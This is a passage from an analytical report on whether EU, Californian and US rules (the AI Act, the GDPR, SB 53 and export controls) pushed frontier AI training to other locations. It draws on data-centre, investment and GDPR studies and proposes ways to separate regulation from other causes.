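The company moved its management, engineers and legal home, which makes this a company relocation. It did not move any frontier training, because it did not train frontier models. It built its agent on Claude and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The computers that had trained the underlying models were part of other companies' operations and were unaffected.

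Other Chinese developers now have a stronger reason to consider following Manus to Singapore, because the November 2026 rule on remote compute applies according to where a customer and its ultimate parent are based. But A&O Shearman notes that the rule also covers customers outside China that train or supply models for users in China. A developer that moved might therefore also have to give up its Chinese customers to avoid the rule.

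### How well the cases fit the prediction

Rules triggered by location were predicted to move facilities but leave products on sale in the same markets. Chinese developers' training abroad fits this prediction well. The chip controls depended on where suppliers sent the chips, so Alibaba and ByteDance trained in South-East Asia and kept serving customers in China. xAI's turbines also fit, although they moved only a short distance and the local permit dispute may not have been the main reason for the move.

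No developer is known to have moved a training run because of copyright law, even though the law that applies depends on where the copying happens. This is probably because too little was at stake. Access to Nvidia's best chips was worth billions of dollars to ByteDance, but developers have apparently not found a clearer copyright exception worth giving up a good site with cheap power.

Manus moved its headquarters, not a data centre, because the rules it faced depended on a company's nationality. The United States has now applied a similar test to rented compute. If BIS enforces it, Chinese developers will gain little by moving their training from Johor to another foreign site, and more of them will probably try to train on Huawei's chips at home.

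## Whether local rules displaced frontier training

Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in South-East Asia shows that a rule can move frontier training, but that rule was another country's export control. The claim about the EU and California is that their own rules on AI, data and copyright drive training away. It depends on four premises:

- The rule makes training in that place harder or more expensive.
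- Moving the training run ends the burden.
- Frontier training was taking place there, or would have been.
- Moving costs less than the burden.

If any of these is false, the rule has not displaced training, though it may have done other damage.

### California companies that train in other states

The claim that local rules displaced frontier training fails in California mainly because the state had little of it to displace. California is not among the main locations of the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits. The five that draw the most power are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. OpenAI uses the one in Texas, Anthropic the one in Indiana and Meta the one in Ohio, although all three companies have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Texas has the most sites on the list (15), followed by Ohio and Virginia (7 each),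 and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). The list is incomplete, and many of the sites both train models and serve users.

Californian companies were training models outside the state before it considered any law on frontier models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 on Microsoft's computers in Iowa in August 2022, 18 months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Electricity prices and the need for land explain the choice of location well. Industrial electricity costs roughly three times as much in California as in Texas, and a gigawatt site can take up hundreds of acres.

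State policy contributes to that price, since Californian utilities charge customers for wildfire prevention and rooftop solar subsidies. Rules on power and land may therefore have pushed data centres out of California, but AI companies were warning about different rules in 2024.

SB 53 could hardly have displaced more training, because a laboratory with its computers in Texas and its researchers in San Francisco has no computers left to move out of California. To avoid even part of the law's light burden, it would have to move its researchers, which is more expensive than moving computers.

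### Europe's share of AI computing

The EU had more large AI supercomputers to lose. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) gives shares of 74 per cent for the United States, 14 per cent for China and 4.8 per cent for the EU in July 2025. Both papers use Epoch AI's data, so their estimates are not independent. The data covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the sample is broadly representative.

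The Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) gives separate monthly figures for three EU countries.

| Date | Share held by France, Germany and Italy | Their capacity (January 2021 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 10% | 1 |
| January 2023 | 7% | 2.8 |
| August 2024 | 2% | 4.8 |
| July 2025 | 3% | 14.6 |

These figures are more reliable for the trend than for exact shares, because they give the United States only 64 per cent in July 2025. The three countries increased their capacity almost fifteenfold in four and a half years, while American capacity grew 77-fold. Europe fell behind because it built more slowly, not because companies moved machines out.

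The AI Act does not fit the timing of the decline. The three countries' share had already dropped to 2 per cent when the Act entered into force in August 2024, and the share rose slightly over the following year. Companies may have anticipated the Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, but that first draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The GDPR fits little better, because more than two and a half years after it took effect, the three countries still had a 10 per cent share.

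The shift to company-owned supercomputers explains more of the American lead than local rules do. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Many of Europe's large machines, such as Leonardo in Bologna, were public and built for science, and governments did not keep up with private spending. Epoch AI attributes the American lead largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of which are American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which includes their sites abroad.

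Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives a more recent estimate. It puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent in 2026, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025, and projects a rise to 8 per cent in 2028 before a fall to just above 5 per cent in 2031. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of the projects they have announced.

A country's share of data centres is only a rough guide to its share of training, because a customer in Paris can rent chips in Texas. The split is even more lopsided when models are sorted by developer, with American and Chinese developers accounting for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models on a dashboard that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's data. Sorting this way counts a model that Alibaba trained in Malaysia as Chinese, so it shows where developers are based, not where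 they train.

Strict data protection has not kept large data centres out of the EU entirely. Dublin is the only European market among the world's 20 largest for hyperscale data centres, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026). It is also home to the regulator that asked Meta to pause its training on users' posts. Most of Dublin's capacity stores data and runs ordinary software, so its ranking is only weak evidence about training.

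### EU rules that depend on where training takes place

A developer that moves a training run out of the EU still has duties under the AI Act if it sells the model in the EU, and the GDPR can still apply to Europeans' data. Other burdens depend on location. EU copyright law covers copying works on a server in Germany but may not cover copying them in Texas. The GDPR also covers all personal data that a firm established in the EU handles for its business there, including Americans' data. An American developer with no European office does not have to apply the GDPR to Americans' data.

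National rules on land and power can rule out a frontier training site. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, reports that the Netherlands has banned data centres above 70 MW in most of the country because its grid is short of capacity. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws almost 18 times that limit. A Dutch developer that wanted a site of that size would have to build elsewhere, but it could choose France and remain under the same AI Act.

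Mistral, a Paris company and the EU's best-known developer of large language models, has more reason than most to consider training outside the EU. In the 2023 paper on its first model, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, for help with computing. CoreWeave had no European data centres at the time, so Mistral probably did part of the work in the United States. If so, it probably did so because CoreWeave had chips available, not because of the AI Act, which was still a draft.

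Mistral has since invested in capacity inside the EU. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) includes a Mistral campus in France among 101 known AI computing projects in Europe. In February 2026, the company also announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres. Sweden applies the same EU law as France but has cheap hydropower, so Mistral seems to have chosen it for its electricity.

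In July 2025 Mistral joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. It kept building in the EU anyway, which suggests that the rules were less of a burden than leaving would have been. However, Mistral markets itself as independent of American technology, and some customers choose it because it trains and runs its models in Europe. A developer without that selling point might leave.

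Nobody has identified a frontier training run that a company moved out of the EU because of these rules, so the claim that they displaced existing training has little support. It is much harder to test the claim about training that would have taken place in Europe if more laboratories had formed there.

### Laboratories that never formed in Europe

European rules could plausibly have kept laboratories from forming because they apply sooner to founders in Europe, even if they are the same for everyone who eventually sells there. A founder in Paris must apply the GDPR to all the personal data in a training set from the start, while a founder in Texas with no European users can postpone compliance until the company is large enough to hire lawyers.

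Mistral's three founders started the company despite this obstacle in spring 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect and during the negotiations on the AI Act. Two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama model in Paris. But one successful start-up is not enough to tell how many others would have formed under looser rules, so the other possible causes have to be weighed.

Money is the most obvious explanation, other than local rules, for where frontier training happens. Haag reports that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was more than $470 billion in the United States, about $50 billion in the EU and $28 billion in the UK. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for a European start-up. OpenAI's round in February 2026 was more than 50 times as large. American technology companies can also pay for training from their profits. The Carnegie Endowment expects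 the largest of them to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

European savings rarely reach start-ups. According to *AI Preparedness*, a report from the European think tank CFG, pension assets equal 32 per cent of GDP in the EU and 142 per cent in the United States. European pension funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, while American funds put in 1.9 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives venture holdings of about 0.006 per cent of GDP in the EU and 2.7 per cent in the United States, which is more than 400 times as much.

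Investors may avoid Europe partly because of its rules, so capital and regulation are not fully separate explanations. CFG does blame legal differences between the 27 member states, but specifically those in insolvency law and financial supervision. It also reports that about 30 per cent of Europe's unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021. The GDPR applied for less than four of those years, so it cannot explain the whole pattern.

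Comparing countries also weakens the case against the GDPR. Dividing Haag's investment totals by population gives about $400 per person in the UK and $110 in the EU, though both applied the GDPR from 2018. Japan's figure is only about $50 despite lighter rules. It has let companies train on copyrighted works since 2019 and has no equivalent of the AI Act's fines. These comparisons are crude, since London is a financial centre and Japan differs from Europe in many ways.

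In 2023 industrial users in the EU paid roughly two and a half times the American price for electricity. But Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy had made up only about 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the higher price would have added about 3 to 9 per cent to the total. Waiting for a grid connection probably does more harm, because a developer whose site opens two years late misses several generations of models. Carnegie finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

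Europe also spreads its computing thinly. Silicon Continent argues that 4.8 per cent of the world's compute would be enough to work near the frontier if it were concentrated in a few places. Power prices for businesses range from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland to 25 in Cyprus, so grouping data centres where power is cheap would make economic sense. But the EU's budget is too small to share the gains between countries, and each government wants its own data centre.

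Europe trains many good researchers but has trouble keeping them. In 2022 about 8 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8 per cent in the UK, while most worked in the United States. New laboratories tend to form near old ones, because researchers leave together and hire former colleagues. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI and stayed in San Francisco. An early American lead could therefore have lasted even under the same laws on both continents.

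Google DeepMind shows that an AI laboratory's talent, capital and training sites need not be in the same country. It started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In November and December 2020, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applied in the UK, DeepMind trained its language model Gopher in a Google data centre in the US state of Georgia. A frontier laboratory could thus grow under the GDPR, but DeepMind did so with its American owner's money and chips, and much of its training took place where those chips already were.

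The EU has about 450 million people, so a small market does not explain Europe's position. But the market's size gives European developers only a limited advantage, because Californian companies can sell to the same people over the internet. The EU's 24 official languages also make it harder for a start-up to reach the whole market at once.

In April 2026 the AI Office asked more than 100 experts how Europe could catch up. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that they considered computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, legal certainty about copyright and data protection in training, and better ways to attract and keep talent.

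The experts therefore treated regulation as a real obstacle but not the most urgent one. This ranking warrants some caution because many of them came from companies and investors that would benefit from public spending on compute, and the office that summarised their views also enforces the AI Act. But companies with grievances against EU law had good reason to raise them at the meeting, and the published summary does include the legal problems.

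### What the GDPR did to firms, investors and apps

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects on other kinds of business, which gives some idea of how much a privacy law can discourage activity. None of these studies covered frontier training.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider to compare the change in European firms' behaviour after the GDPR with the change at similar American firms. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups equally. European firms stored 26 per cent less data and processed 15 per cent less than they would have without the GDPR.

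Demirer and colleagues then estimated that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because data was a small part of them. The rise in total costs is roughly data's share of costs multiplied by 22 per cent, so if a frontier developer spent 10 per cent of its budget on data, its costs would rise by about 2 per cent, which is too little to justify moving a large training site.

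That calculation leaves out the possibility that a regulator bans the use of some data altogether. The study also found that data and computation are strong complements, so a developer that lost important data could not easily make up for it by buying more chips. However, training on text generated by other models has made developers less dependent on personal data.

Investment bears more directly on whether laboratories form. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent and the money raised in the average deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

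These results cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison also exaggerates the loss if some investors moved their money from European to American start-ups, because that money counts as both a fall in Europe and a rise in the United States.

Even if both effects in this study applied to AI and lasted, most of the investment gap would remain unexplained. Together they would leave investment at about half its normal level (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.5). Without the GDPR, the EU's $50 billion of AI investment would then have been about $100 billion, still only about a fifth of the American total. This estimate overstates the law's direct effect, since the $50 billion includes more than five years before the law applied. It could understate the long-term effect, however, if a laboratory prevented in 2018 would have led to several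 others by 2026.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) give the largest estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by about half in the quarters after the law took effect. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, so the loss included apps that people wanted.

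Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group of apps unaffected by the law. Other changes in the app store could have removed apps at the same time, so the study probably overestimates how many left because of the law. App developers are also only loosely comparable to frontier laboratories. Someone can build an app in a few weeks and abandon it when a new law requires paperwork, but a company that needs billions of dollars for chips has investors who can pay for lawyers. The study is more relevant to small teams that might have grown into laboratories.

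### Lost sales, missing data and compliance work

Local rules could also slow frontier training without moving it. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their rising revenue and funding. A developer that earns less in Europe may therefore buy fewer chips for its sites in Texas.

A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Consider a developer about the size of Anthropic at the start of 2026, with revenue of $14 billion a year and computing capacity equal to 1.2 million H100 chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour, its compute costs about $21 billion a year (1.2 million × 8,760 hours × $2). Suppose that the EU provides a fifth of its revenue, or $2.8 billion, which is somewhat below Europe's share of Apple's sales. The loss from a delay is then

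lost revenue = EU revenue × share affected × days of delay ÷ 365.

| Case | Share of EU revenue affected | Delay | Lost revenue | Compared with yearly compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product arrives late | 10% | 70 days | $54 million | 0.3% |
| Every product arrives late | 100% | 70 days | $537 million | 2.6% |
| The developer leaves the EU market | 100% | A year | $2.8 billion | 13% |

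The 70-day delay is close to the wait for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app. The delay in the first row resembles those GovAI recorded, although GovAI found none in early 2026. It costs less than the developer spends on computing in a day. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $420 million, or 2 per cent of compute spending.

Leaving the EU market would hurt a developer much more, but would still not put it far behind. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a 13 per cent cut in training compute would put a developer about five weeks behind schedule.

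These figures probably overstate the effect on training. Serving European customers costs money, so the lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, and developers pay for chips partly with investors' money. When chips are scarce, a developer that withholds a product can also train on some of the chips that would have served Europeans. But a long absence could lose customers for good, and investors might value a company less without access to Europe.

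Missing data affects what a model learns more than it affects where or how often a company trains. Meta left Europeans' posts out of its training for almost a year but kept training elsewhere. This probably left its models weaker in European languages and local topics, which matters more to Europeans than to Meta's position at the frontier.

A hundred compliance staff at $500,000 a year each would cost the developer in the example $50 million, or only about 0.2 per cent of its compute spending. The burden could be greater if the work took time from the few researchers who know how to run a large training job. Lawyers can write a copyright policy without them, but only engineers who know the model can test it for dangerous abilities. A developer that already runs such tests for its own safety framework loses less time.

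### How to separate rules from other causes

The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day in May 2018, shortly before language models began to need enormous private investment. A comparison between the EU and the United States after that date therefore mixes the law's effects with those of American capital, cheaper power and existing laboratories. More years of data do not solve this, because these advantages grew together.

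A better comparison would follow researchers who leave the same laboratories to start companies. Google DeepMind and Meta have employed similar people in London and Paris, so a study could record where those who left founded their companies, who funded them and where they trained their first models. The comparison would be most useful if a location-based rule changed on only one side of the Channel, for instance if the UK permitted commercial training on copyrighted works and the EU did not. If founders with similar backgrounds and funding offers then chose London more often than before, the rule would be a likely cause. A sales-based law such as the AI Act would be a poor test because a London company would still have to obey it to sell in Paris.

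The American moratoria offer a quicker test for data centres. Those in New York and Texas cover only sites above a certain size, so researchers could compare projects just above each threshold with projects just below it, which have similar access to power, land and money, and record which ones went to another state or country. To find out whether frontier training moved too, they would also need to know what each site was for and where the developer would otherwise have trained, and companies rarely publish either.
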